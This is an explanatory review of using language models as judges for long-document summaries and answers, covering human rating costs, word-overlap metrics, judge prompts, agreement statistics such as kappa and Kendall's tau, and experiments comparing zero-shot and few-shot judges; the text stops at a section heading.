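# Zero-shot and few-shot LLM judges in long-context evaluation, and whether they measure what human raters measure

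## How language models came to grade answers about long documents

Long-context evaluation tests how well a language model handles inputs of many thousands of tokens, such as a novel or the filings in a lawsuit. (A token is a word or a piece of one; 100,000 tokens of English make roughly 75,000 words.) Some of these tests have one right answer, which a program can check. A summary has no single right form, so developers comparing summarising models need another way to score the output. Until about 2023, they mostly paid people to rate the summaries or counted the words that each summary shared with a human-written one. Since then, many developers have used a second language model, called the judge, which receives the summary and scoring instructions and returns a score.

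### Scoring a summary of a novel

One model's summary of a recent novel stated that a writer's mother discovers that her daughter's manuscript was sold and confronts the woman who sold it. The mother never does this in the book, but the sentence is fluent and plausible, and only someone who knows the book can tell that it is false.

For *FABLES*, Kim, Chang and colleagues (2024) paid people to check the claims in summaries of 26 novels with a mean length of 121,000 tokens. They considered it infeasible to pay people to read books that long just for the rating, so they recruited 14 people who had already read the novels for pleasure. The books also had to be new, because famous novels, and summaries of them, are probably in models' training data. GPT-4 split each summary into claims, and the raters marked each claim as faithful, unfaithful, partly supported or impossible to verify, quoting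 passages as evidence where they could. Checking five summaries of one book took a rater about 11 hours and cost $200, or $40 per summary, not counting the time spent reading the novel.

Checking the claims was not easy, even with the full text at hand. Refuting about half of the unfaithful claims required indirect reasoning about the story, and one rater said that an accurate citation for a claim about writing style would be the whole book.

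Much of the expense comes from reading the source. For *BooookScore*, Chang, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked people to mark confusing passages in book summaries without consulting the books, and each summary took about 30 minutes and cost $15. Raters can struggle with much shorter texts too. For *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering*, Krishna, Roy and Iyyer (2021) interviewed people who had compared pairs of paragraph-length answers. The raters found the length taxing and often knew too little about the topic to tell whether an answer was correct.

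### Why researchers stopped trusting word overlap

The cheap alternative was ROUGE, a family of metrics that compare a model's output with a reference, meaning a human-written or verified answer. As *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization* (2022) explains, ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed. Dividing the number of matches by the length of the output gives precision, and dividing it by the length of the reference gives recall. Researchers often combine the two as F1:

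F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

ROUGE-L can score a wrong answer above a correct paraphrase. If the reference is "The heir refuses the throne and leaves the city," the fair paraphrase "She turns down the crown and departs" gets an F1 of only 0.25, because the two sentences share only "the" and "and." "The heir leaves the throne and refuses the city" gets 0.78, even though it swaps what the heir refuses and what she leaves.

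According to *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles* (2016), researchers accepted this because ROUGE correlated well with human scores on the DUC datasets, an early series of shared summarisation tests. But by 2008 Conroy and Dang had found that some systems with high ROUGE scores did not receive correspondingly high human ratings for language and responsiveness.

The failures became harder to excuse as models improved. Krishna and colleagues examined ROUGE-L scores on ELI5, a collection of Reddit questions with paragraph-length answers. Copying the question five times scored 20.0 out of 100, more than the 16.1 scored by a real question-answering system. Their own model scored 24.4, above the 21.2 for the longest human answer, yet people preferred the human answer in 68% of comparisons and the model's in 14%.

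Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022) found a similar reversal in *News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3*. Readers chose GPT-3's summary as the best for 58% of 100 CNN articles, against 36% for BRIO, a system trained on reference summaries. But GPT-3 scored about 7 points lower than BRIO on ROUGE-L. The comparison is slightly inexact because readers judged summaries of articles from 2022, while the ROUGE scores came from an older test set, but the difference in articles seems unlikely to explain a reversal of that size.

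Unlike those two studies, *L-Eval* (An, Gong and colleagues, 2023) used long source documents, with inputs of 3,000 to 200,000 tokens. Three people scored seven models' answers to 85 questions, and the researchers compared the resulting ranking with automatic ones. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings order every pair of models the same way and −1 when they disagree on every pair. ROUGE-L, a word-matching metric, reached about 0.5, which means it put roughly five of the 21 pairs in the wrong order. When the researchers told the models how many words to write, tau for ROUGE-L rose to 0.8. Answers of the wrong length had therefore caused a good part of the disagreement, and word matching itself somewhat less than its reputation suggests. With the same length instruction, a GPT-4 judge reached 1.

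That is a striking number, though it describes the order of seven models and leaves open how well the judge scored any single answer.

### From human raters to judges

The simplest way to replace a human rater with a language model is to give the model the same instructions, text samples and questions. Chiang and Lee (2023) did this in *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluation?* and found that the models gave higher ratings to texts that human experts also rated higher.

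Other early results were less encouraging. Wolfe's *Using LLMs for Evaluation* traces the use of GPT-4 as an evaluator to a report that appeared within ten days of the model's release. GPT-4 preferred its own answers to GPT-3's in 88% of cases in that report, while human raters preferred them in 48%. Only the human raters could declare a tie, which may account for some of the gap. The method still spread quickly, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gave it the name people still use, "LLM-as-a-judge".

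### What a judge prompt contains

A zero-shot judge works from instructions alone. An invented prompt for the novel might look like this:

> Compare the summary below with the reference summary of the same novel. Score its accuracy from 1 to 3.
>
> 3 = no statement conflicts with the reference.
> 2 = a minor detail conflicts with the reference.
> 1 = a main event conflicts with the reference.
>
> Reference: [human-written summary]
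> Summary to score: [model's summary]
> Reply with the score only.

The three lines that explain the scores are the rubric. A few-shot judge gets the same instructions plus a small number of scored examples, that is, answers together with the scores they should receive:

> Compare the summary below with the reference summary of the same novel. Score its accuracy from 1 to 3.
>
> 3 = no statement conflicts with the reference.
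> 2 = a minor detail conflicts with the reference.
> 1 = a main event conflicts with the reference.
>
> Example A. Reference: Mara inherits a lighthouse, sells it to pay her brother's debts and moves inland. Summary: Mara sells her lighthouse to clear her brother's debts. Score: 3
>
> Example B. Reference: Mara inherits a lighthouse, sells it to pay her brother's debts and moves inland. Summary: Mara keeps the lighthouse, and her brother pays his own debts. Score: 1
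>
> Reference: [human-written summary]
> Summary to score: [model's summary]
> Reply with the score only.

Example A leaves out Mara's move inland and still earns a 3. The rubric doesn't cover omissions, so the judge has to learn from the example that an incomplete answer can earn that score. Human raters might score the omission differently. Neither example shows a 2, so the judge has to work out that score from the rubric.

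Scored examples are hard to include when documents are long. If the judge checks summaries against whole novels, each complete example adds another novel to the prompt. Chang and colleagues avoided this by limiting their judge to coherence, which it can assess without the book. Their prompt contains two full summaries with 42 sentence-level annotations, and a summary's score is the share of its sentences in which the judge finds nothing confusing. Human checkers accepted 78.2% of the errors that the judge marked and 79.7% of those that people had marked. Chang and colleagues also observed informally that precision fell noticeably in early trials without definitions and examples. Because those trials left out both, they cannot show how much the examples contributed.

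In both prompts above, the judge scores one answer at a time, which is called pointwise judging. In pairwise judging, it receives two answers to the same question and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds a listwise form, in which the judge ranks several answers together, and treats the rubric and the reference as optional additions to any of the three forms. According to Wolfe, pointwise scores fluctuate more than pairwise judgments, but comparing every pair soon becomes impractical. Twenty models make 190 pairs for each question.

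"Few-shot" is ambiguous in this literature because an evaluation involves at least two prompts, including one for the model under test and one for the judge, and either can contain examples. *HELMET* (Yen, Gao and colleagues, 2024) puts examples in both. L-Eval has a "16-shot" mathematics task in which the worked problems make up the long input. From here on, "zero-shot" and "few-shot" describe only the judge's prompt.

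### What the judge reads

"Long" can refer to the input or the output. In FABLES, the input is a novel of 121,000 tokens and the output is a summary of about 600. A research report written in answer to a brief question has a short input and a long output. Chen and colleagues built their benchmark, LongJudgeBench, around long outputs, which average about 9,250 tokens, compared with averages of 94 to 446 in seven earlier benchmarks for judges. Grading a long report means checking its organisation, coverage and consistency across sections, whereas checking a short summary against a novel mostly means finding and connecting evidence. A judge's success at one task is therefore weak evidence about its ability at the other.

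Kim and colleagues varied how much of the long source the judge received. They asked zero-shot judges to label 723 claims from seven of the books. Human raters had marked 69 of these claims as unfaithful. F1 here combines the share of the judge's labels that were right with the share of the relevant claims that it caught.

| Evidence in the prompt | Judge | F1, faithful claims | F1, unfaithful claims |
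|---|---|---|---|
| None | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.305 | 0.167 |
| Passages that the raters quoted | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.675 | 0.259 |
| Passages from a keyword search | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.779 | 0.249 |
| Whole book | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.932 | 0.386 |
| Whole book | Claude 3 Opus | 0.955 | 0.582 |

A judge that called every claim faithful would score 0.950 in the column for faithful claims, since 654 of the 723 claims were faithful, so the high scores in that column are not very informative. The last column is more useful, and even the best judge did poorly there. Reading the whole book helped a good deal. Surprisingly, the raters' own quotations did not help much, perhaps because short quotations make little sense out of context.

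Those models date from 2024, and newer ones do better on long inputs, though not uniformly. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) covers judges choosing between two responses to a context of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. Kev-4B, a small decision model, was right on 62.5% of 216 items, compared with about 50% for guessing. GPT-5.6 was about 19 percentage points more accurate.

Many judges never receive the source document. The GPT-4 judge in L-Eval could not fit the documents into its prompt, so An and colleagues had it rely mainly on the reference answer. They also instructed it to give no credit for details that the reference did not mention, since it could not check them. This precaution is sensible, but it means that a true and useful detail gets no credit if the person who wrote the reference left it out. Such a judge measures agreement with the reference, which approximates faithfulness to the document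 only as well as the reference covers the document.

### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the degree to which repeated or equivalent measurements give the same result. Validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality, or construct, that its users take it to measure. A judge that always gives the longer summary the higher score is perfectly reliable. It would also agree with human raters who happened to favour the longer summaries in a test, but its scores still wouldn't measure faithfulness. Zheng and colleagues made a similar distinction when they warned that "high consistency may not imply high accuracy."

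An evaluation needs to state which quality it measures, because answers about documents can be good in different ways. In *Evaluating Long-Context Question & Answer Systems*, Yan distinguishes faithfulness, which means relying only on the source, from helpfulness. For example, if a user asks what happens when a tenant misses a payment, the reply that clause 4.2 of the lease covers missed payments is faithful but not very helpful.

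Human raters do not share a single standard either. Yan cites research in which subject experts preferred comprehensive and faithful answers, while crowd workers put more weight on surface features. In the news study by Goyal and colleagues, GPT-3's summaries clearly won the majority vote, but they were the unanimous choice of an article's three raters in fewer than 30% of cases.

This leaves two questions about any judge of long-document answers. The first is whether scored examples in its prompt bring its scores closer to those of human raters. The second is whether agreement between the judge and the raters shows that they are measuring the same thing.

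## What agreement statistics can and cannot show

Whether scored examples bring a judge closer to human raters depends on how a researcher measures agreement. The usual statistics respond to different errors, so they can rank two judges differently even when both have scored the same few answers.

### Two judges and six answers

Suppose people score three answers from model A and three from model B on a scale of 1 to 5, and two LLM judges score the same answers.

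| Rater | Model A | Model B | Mean for A | Mean for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4 | 2.33 | 3.00 |
| Judge P | 2, 3, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | 3.33 | 4.00 |
| Judge Q | 1, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 4 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

Judge P never matches the human score, but it is always exactly one point higher, so B beats A by 0.67 points, as it does with the human scores. Judge Q matches the human score on four of the six answers, but its two errors raise A's score and lower B's, so A wins.

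| Statistic | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0% | 67% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.20 | 0.52 |
| Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Spearman's rho | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Kendall's tau-b | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Intraclass correlation | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Mean absolute error | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Leniency | +1.00 | +0.17 |

Four of these figures favour Q, two clearly favour P, and the other two hardly separate them.

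### Matching the scores

Percent agreement is the simplest measure:

percent agreement = 100 × identical scores / answers scored

Percent agreement treats a score that is one point off the same as one that is four points off. It also overrates a judge that has only picked up which label is common. On the 723 FABLES claims, for example, a judge that called every claim faithful would agree with the human raters 90% of the time without catching any errors.

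Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that two raters would reach by guessing at their usual rates:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of identical labels. To get p_e, one multiplies the two raters' rates for each label and adds the products. For the judge that calls everything faithful, p_o and p_e are both 0.90, so kappa is 0. *Reliability without Validity* (2026), an audit of judges, calls the difference between raw agreement and kappa "kappa deflation".

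The difference between raw agreement and kappa is meaningful only if both come from the same data. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reports a median raw agreement with experts of 0.83 across 13 studies and a median kappa of 0.78 across 10. With two equally common labels, 83% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.66. The two medians are probably so close because they cover different sets of studies, so their closeness does not show that chance contributes little to agreement.

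Kappa still ignores the size of a disagreement. Judge P is always one point too high and gets −0.20, and a judge that confused 1s with 5s could do equally badly. Quadratic weighted kappa counts each disagreement by the square of its size:

weighted kappa = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average squared difference between the human score and the judge's score for the same answer. D_e is the average squared difference across all possible pairings of a human score with a judge score. The coefficient, 1 − D_o/D_e, is 1 − 1/3.44, or 0.71, for P and 1 − 0.83/2.72, or 0.69, for Q. It combines constant offsets and scattered errors into one number, so P and Q look about equally good, and the coefficients don't show that the two judges pick different winners.

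### Matching the order

Spearman's rho compares ranks. Each score becomes its position in the list, with tied scores sharing an average position, and then:

rho = covariance of the two sets of ranks / (standard deviation of the human ranks × standard deviation of the judge's ranks)

The same formula applied to the scores themselves gives Pearson's r, which measures how closely the two sets follow a straight line.

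Kendall's tau, which L-Eval applied to models, can also compare the order of single answers. The version that adjusts for ties is tau-b:

tau-b = (C − D) / √((N − T_h) × (N − T_j))

C is the number of pairs that both raters put in the same order, D the number they put in opposite orders, and N the total number of pairs. T_h is the number of pairs that the humans score equally, and T_j is the number that the judge scores equally. Six answers make 15 pairs. Q orders nine of them as the humans do and reverses one, which gives 8/√(13 × 11), or 0.67.

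All three correlations can be high even when one rater is much more lenient than the other. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*, Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 16 practising managers score ten pieces of AI-written business advice. For whether the advice respected the stated constraints, rho between the judge and the managers' mean was 0.898, but the judge's average score was 3.20 out of 5, almost a point and a half below the managers' 4.66.

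Correlations can also hide a judge's failure to use the whole scale. In *Beyond correlation* (Elangovan, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a Mistral judge's coherence scores for news summaries correlated with the median human scores at a rho of 0.56. The judge never gave a 1 and almost never gave a 5, although the median human score was 5 for more than 24% of the summaries.

### Measuring the errors themselves

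Mean absolute error gives the typical size of the judge's errors in points:

mean absolute error = sum of |judge's score − human score| / number of answers

Mean absolute error does not show the direction of the errors. Worse, it can give a good score to a judge that cannot tell answers apart. In the six-answer example, a judge that gave every answer a 3 would have a mean absolute error of 1.00, the same as judge P.

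Leniency keeps the direction:

leniency = judge's mean score − human mean score

But errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average difference. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) tested judges on answers to German law exams. The main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, scored 30 answers written by people, some with AI help. Its scores differed from the human reviewers' mean by an average of −0.01 points out of 100, but its mean absolute error was 10.8 points. Judge Q has the same problem on a small scale. Its overall leniency of +0.17 averages +0.67 for model A and −0.33 for model B, and that difference changes the winner.

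The intraclass correlation, or ICC, divides the variation in scores into parts. Several versions exist, and the one relevant here penalises leniency:

ICC = V_answers / (V_answers + V_raters + V_rest)

V_answers is the variance from real differences between the answers, V_raters is the variance from some raters being more generous than others, and V_rest is the remaining variance. Like weighted kappa, the ICC cannot show whether a judge's agreement was lowered by a harmless constant offset or by errors that favour one model. It is more useful for describing the human raters. To get the reliability of the mean of k raters, one divides V_raters and V_rest by k. Nagl and colleagues found an ICC of 0.63 for a single reviewer and 0.84 for the mean of three, so the mean is a much more reliable standard than any one reviewer.

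### Which statistic suits which use

A developer who wants to know which model is better can tolerate judge P because its offset is the same for both models. The developer can also measure that offset on a human-rated sample and subtract it. With only two models, Kendall's tau between the human and judge rankings is 1 for P and −1 for Q. Q's item-level tau of 0.67 does not show that Q reverses the human ranking.

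A developer who wants to release only answers above a pass mark has different needs. If the pass mark is 3, humans pass three of the six answers and P passes five. Q also passes three, but not the same three as humans.

The pattern of P and Q also appears in real data, where the judge that agreed with people more often on single items gave the worse estimate of the win rate. Elangovan and colleagues looked at 38 comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which people preferred GPT-4 53% of the time. A GPT-4 judge matched the human majority on 61% of the comparisons, and a Claude 3 Sonnet judge on only 50%. But the GPT-4 judge put GPT-4's win rate at 74%, while Sonnet's estimate of 45% was closer to the human figure. With only 38 comparisons, this could easily be luck.

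In the legal study, Nagl and colleagues used six judges to score the same answers from 12 systems. The most generous, Qwen3.5-397B, passed 88% of them, against 62% for the main judge, but the two ranked the systems in nearly the same order, with a rho of 0.92. After the researchers subtracted Qwen's measured leniency, its pass rate fell to 58%. The choice of judge therefore had a large effect on the pass rate but little on the ranking. But the 0.92 measures agreement between two judges, which can share an error that people would not make.

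A judge's leniency also varied with whether a person or a language model wrote the answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored people's answers 6.8 points higher than the reviewers did, and language models' answers 18.2 points higher. Subtracting 6.8 points from its scores for model output would remove less than half of the excess.

### Human agreement as a benchmark

People who rate the same answer often disagree, so it makes little sense to expect an LLM judge to agree with them perfectly. Researchers therefore ask several people to rate the same answers and use the agreement between them as a benchmark. The most common method is to compute an agreement statistic for every pair of raters and average the results.

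Comparing a judge with the raters' majority or mean, instead of with each rater, can make the judge look as good as the raters when it is worse. Suppose three people label claims as faithful or unfaithful. Each is right 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. Any two of them agree on 68% of the claims (0.8² + 0.2²). Their majority is right about 90% of the time, because two raters usually outvote the third's mistake. A fourth person of the same ability would agree with that majority on 74% of the claims, more than the raters agree with one another, only because the majority is right more often than any single rater. A judge that was right on just 73% of the claims would reach 68% agreement with the majority and appear to equal the human raters.

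Correlations behave in the same way. If raters are equally reliable and correlate with one another at r, a new rater of the same quality should correlate with the mean of m existing raters at about:

expected correlation = r × √m / √(1 + (m − 1) × r)

This changes how to read the validation of GPT-5's scores in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about how overselling or underselling a chatbot affects users' opinions of it. The 162 participants used chatbots to make images, job-application messages and funny acronyms, and GPT-5 scored the results. To check those scores, three people from the researchers' lab scored 54 submissions for each task. The first two columns of figures below are the study's Spearman correlations, and the last gives the formula's results.

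| Task | Between pairs of humans | Judge and mean of three humans | Expected for a fourth human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | 0.387 | 0.575 | 0.50 |
| Messages | 0.280 | 0.171 | 0.39 |
| Acronyms | 0.226 | 0.156 | 0.32 |
| Average | 0.298 | 0.301 | 0.41 |

Morabito and colleagues concluded from the two averages, 0.298 and 0.301, that the judge agreed with the raters about as closely as the raters agreed with each other. The two averages are not directly comparable, and a fourth human would probably have reached about 0.41. The average also hides that GPT-5 did well on the images, where it could compare each submission with a target picture, and poorly on persuasiveness and humour. The formula behind the 0.41 estimate is only approximate for rank correlations, and with 54 submissions each figure could be off by 0.2 or more, so the general pattern is more reliable than any single row.

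The same study describes human agreement as the practical ceiling for a judge on such subjective tasks, but its own image result is above it. A judge can correlate with the raters' mean much better than the raters correlate with one another if it follows what their ratings have in common and adds little noise.

This seems to have happened with the managers. The average correlation between two managers was only 0.158, while the judge's correlation with the mean of all 16 was 0.715. Averaging explains only part of the difference, because the formula predicts that a seventeenth manager's correlation with that mean would be only about 0.34. The judge therefore matched the panel's shared ordering more closely than a typical manager would have, even though it scored the advice about a point lower overall.

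### Fairer comparisons with a human rater

A simple remedy is to compare the judge with each person separately. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) does this by computing kappa between the judge and each of three humans, averaging the three values and setting the result beside a human-to-human kappa of 0.801. It then checks how far the judge's kappa lies from the human average:

z = (judge's kappa − human average) / standard deviation among the humans

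With only three human raters, the standard deviation is a rough estimate, so a judge may pass as human-like because those three people varied a lot.

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a stricter procedure. It sets aside one human rater at a time and tests whether the judge or that person comes closer to the remaining raters. The judge gets a small allowance for being cheaper and passes if it wins against at least half of the humans.

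Nagl and colleagues applied this test with five reviewers. GPT-5.4-mini passed on the answers written by people, winning against three reviewers, but won against none on the answers written by language models. Its correlation with the reviewers' mean also dropped, from 0.76 to 0.64. This is worrying for a benchmark of language models, but the evidence is weak, since the second set had only 15 answers and a judge can fail such a small test without being worse than the reviewers. The evidence for the pass was no stronger, because its uncertainty range included failure.

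The original test requires the same people to rate every item, which is rare in large projects. *AltRA-Test* (2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a small panel of human ratings for each item, replaces one rating with the judge's, and checks whether agreement within the mixed panel is not meaningfully lower than within the all-human panel. About 100 items were often enough.

Under any of these designs, disagreement among people can also make a poor judge look good. If two people give opposite yes-or-no labels, even a coin toss must match one of them. Elangovan and colleagues examined this with a large set of sentence pairs, in which five people had decided whether the second sentence follows from the first. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected statistic, was 0.70 among the humans and 0.72 between a Claude 3 Sonnet judge and the human majority, so the judge appeared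 to do at least as well as a person.

They then split the pairs by how much the humans agreed. Where at most three of the five chose the same label, alpha was 0.04 among the humans and 0.37 for the judge. On the 58% of pairs where all five agreed, it was 1.00 for the humans and 0.83 for the judge. The humans scored 1.00 because the researchers selected those pairs for unanimity, and a sixth human rater would not have reached it either. Still, the judge contradicted some verdicts that all five people shared, which the overall figures did not show.

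### How the choice of answers changes the figures

The same judge can get quite different agreement figures from two validation samples, partly because the samples differ in their range of answer quality. Suppose V_answers is 4 and the other two variances add up to 1, which gives an ICC of 0.80. If a later benchmark includes only strong models, V_answers might shrink to 1. The ICC then drops to 0.50, even though the raters make the same errors as before. Correlations drop for the same reason, while mean absolute error stays the same. In the extreme case, a judge gives every answer the same score and the correlation is undefined. Nagl and colleagues ran into this when they broke their judge's scores down by criterion.

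Researchers can also be too quick to blame a low correlation on a narrow range of scores. Ozturk Birim and colleagues found a rho of 0.530 for whether advice was practical to carry out, and attributed it to near-ceiling scores. The managers' average score was 4.61 for practicality, but it was even higher, 4.66, for respect for constraints, where rho was 0.898. The judge's scores were higher for practicality than for constraints, so the explanation may be partly right, but with ten pieces of advice, chance could account for much of the difference between the two correlations.

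A related problem is that a five-point scale forces many ties. A version of Kendall's tau that divides by all pairs, including tied ones, would give judge P only 13/15, or 0.87, even though its order is identical to the human one. Tau-b avoids this, but Elangovan and colleagues note that researchers still dispute how well rank correlations handle many ties. The median of several ratings produces more ties than the mean, and in one of their comparisons, switching from the median to the mean raised rho from 0.49 to 0.60.

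Unbalanced labels affect kappa most. If humans mark five of 100 claims as unfaithful and a judge also marks five, but only one of those claims is the same, they agree on 92% of the claims and kappa is 0.16. If the humans and the judge each marked half of the claims as unfaithful and still agreed on 92%, kappa would be 0.84.

Researchers have drawn opposite conclusions from this. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa because its validation sets are deliberately unbalanced, and reports raw agreement and two alternatives to kappa instead. One of them, PABAK, equals 2 × p_o − 1 when there are two labels. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) prefers kappa to F1 because one label was likely to dominate.

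The choice of statistic should depend on whether the rare label matters. PABAK gives the judge in the example 0.84, although it missed four of the five unfaithful claims. If the purpose is to find false statements in a summary, the low kappa is less misleading, and the plain count of one found out of five is clearer than either. A few disputed cases matter less when the purpose is to see which of two models people overwhelmingly prefer, and Elangovan and colleagues then recommend a statistic that assumes all labels are equally likely.

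Some researchers avoid unbalanced labels by stratifying, or drawing fixed numbers of answers from each group. Morabito and colleagues did this for a second model, which classified participants' messages to the chatbots as collaborative or directive. They drew 100 of 3,171 messages, balanced by task and by the model's label. Kappa was 0.269 between the model and the human majority, and 0.506 among the humans. Balancing stops one easy and common label from dominating the result, but the figures describe the balanced sample and may not hold for all 3,171 messages.

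Balancing a sample can lower one agreement statistic and raise another. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of faithful claims and 60% of unfaithful ones. In a collection where 5% of the claims are unfaithful, it agrees with the human labels 88.5% of the time and has a kappa of 0.29. In a sample balanced by human label, agreement falls to 75% and kappa rises to 0.50. Sampling equal numbers of poor, middling and excellent answers also widens the range of scores, which tends to raise correlations. To estimate percent agreement for the full collection, researchers have to weight each group by its share of that collection. For kappa, they have to rebuild the table of human and judge labels with those weights and recalculate p_o and p_e.

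## Experiments that compare zero-shot and few-shot judges

A clean test of the effect of scored examples keeps the judge, the answers and the human labels the same and changes only whether the prompt contains the examples. Such tests are uncommon, and the ones below used fairly short texts, so they are only indirect evidence about book-length documents.

Zheng and colleagues ran an early comparison of zero-shot and few-shot judges as part of their work on chatbots. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried much larger numbers of examples in *Can Many-Shot In-Context Learning Help LLMs as Evaluators?* Van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) covered the widest range of tasks in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*. Badshah and Sajjad (2025) included a small test in *DAFE*, a study of how to combine several judges. Two studies from autumn 2026 are Thieffry and Martinc's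 *Assessing Readability with LLMs*, which graded the reading level of texts, and *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, which used a few-shot judge to score short stories.

| Study | Judges | Material | Examples in the prompt | Human standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude v1 | Pairs of chatbot answers | 3, with verdicts by GPT-4 | About 3,000 votes from 58 people, mostly graduate students |
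| Song and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4o | Solutions to school maths problems | Up to 512, with scores by GPT-4o | None |
| van den Burg and colleagues, February 2025 | Claude 3 Sonnet, Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3 70B | 29 tasks, including summaries, translations and medical replies | 1 per label, with human labels | Labels from individual raters |
| Badshah and Sajjad, 2025 | GPT-3.5-turbo | Short factual answers | 3, source not reported | Majority of three graduate students |
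| Thieffry and Martinc, September 2026 | Five open models | School texts and other graded reading | 0 to 3 per level | Assigned reading levels |
| *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?*, November 2026 | Llama 3.1 70B and others | Short stories | 5, 7 or 10, with human ratings | Mean of five raters |

### Steadier verdicts

In pairwise judging, a consistent judge picks the same answer whichever one it reads first. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of very similar answers, which they made by having GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 questions twice. They showed each pair to the judges in both orders, then repeated the test with three examples in the prompt: one where the first answer was better, one where the second was better, and one tie.

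| Judge | Examples | Same verdict in both orders | Favoured the first answer | Favoured the second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude v1 | None | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude v1 | 3 | 63.7% | 21.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | None | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 3 | 55.0% | 16.2% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4 | None | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-4 | 3 | 77.5% | 10.0% | 12.5% |

All three judges became more consistent, although GPT-3.5 largely exchanged one bias for another.

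The improvement did not extend to agreement with human raters. Zero-shot GPT-4 agreed with them on 66% of votes about first-turn answers with ties included, and on 85% with ties excluded. The researchers reported that few-shot GPT-4 performed similarly but gave no figure.

The way agreement was measured probably explains part of this. The judge saw each pair in both orders, and a changed verdict counted as a tie, so even the zero-shot judge could not award a win on position alone. Another reason is that GPT-4 wrote the verdicts in the examples, so they gave the judge no new information about what people prefer. The tie example may also have made the judges more likely to declare ties, which would raise consistency on near-identical answers without helping much elsewhere. The longer prompts cost four times as much, and the main experiments kept the zero-shot version.

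Song and colleagues tested a different kind of consistency, whether a judge gives an answer the same score when grading it again. Without examples, GPT-4o changed nearly half of its 1-to-10 scores between two runs. The researchers then gave the judge randomly chosen examples, each with a score and a written reason, and had it grade solutions to 200 maths problems. The two runs agreed more often as the number of examples grew, but the improvement stopped at 256 and 512. Adding unscored questions and solutions made almost no difference.

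This experiment had no human ratings, so it cannot show whether the scores moved closer to human ones. GPT-4o produced the scores and reasons in the examples during an earlier zero-shot run. It also checked quality by comparing evaluations written with and without examples, and it increasingly favoured those written with them. Song and colleagues defended the approach by arguing that fully accurate evaluation is difficult and that highly consistent scores may be good enough.

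That seems too generous, because a score can be reliable without being valid. Examples scored by the judge itself may well pull new scores towards its usual ones, making them steadier without correcting any leniency. The maths problems come with correct answers, so the researchers could have checked whether wrong solutions got lower scores, but they reported no such check.

### Small and uneven gains in agreement

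van den Burg and colleagues supplied what those two experiments lacked, namely examples with human labels. For each task, they gave the judge one example of every possible label, choosing items on which the human raters had agreed. Their measure, accuracy, is percent agreement with each human rater, averaged over the raters.

The examples hardly changed average accuracy, which rose by 0.8 percentage points for Claude 3 Sonnet and 1.1 for Mixtral, and fell by 1.4 for Llama 3. Accuracy on some individual tasks changed much more, particularly for Mixtral, whose changes had a standard deviation of almost 20 points. Its accuracy in judging the coherence of one set of reasoning answers rose from 39.4% to 86.3%, while its accuracy in judging the factual consistency of news summaries fell from 68.8% to 12.0%.

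Claude's results varied less but were no more encouraging. It improved on 15 tasks, got worse on 13 and stayed the same on one. Its average gain came entirely from judging the fluency of news summaries, where its accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.6%. Without that task, its average would have fallen by 0.3 points.

All three judges got worse when given scored examples on factual consistency, which is the closest of the 29 tasks to checking whether a summary is faithful to a long document. Claude fell from 83.6% to 75.0%, Llama 3 fell from 68.8% to 36.6%, and Mixtral also fell sharply. One possible reason is that including an example of every label makes low scores look more common than they are. These results give little support to the idea that a few human-scored examples reliably help a judge recognise unfaithful summaries.

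Badshah and Sajjad found a small gain from few-shot prompting on an easier task. GPT-3.5-turbo was given the correct answers in its prompt and judged whether short answers by another model, Mistral 7B, were true or false. Three examples raised macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two verdicts, by about 2%. The zero-shot judge had little room to improve, because its macro-F1 was already between 0.86 and 0.95 on the four main sets of 300 questions.

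They also noticed that on questions that require connecting facts from several sources, the judge sometimes followed the structure of the examples even when the question needed different reasoning. They did not count how often this happened, so it is hard to say whether it outweighs the 2% gain. It would be a concern for summaries of novels, where one false claim may come from mixing up two characters and the next from misplacing an event.

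### Better labels without a better order

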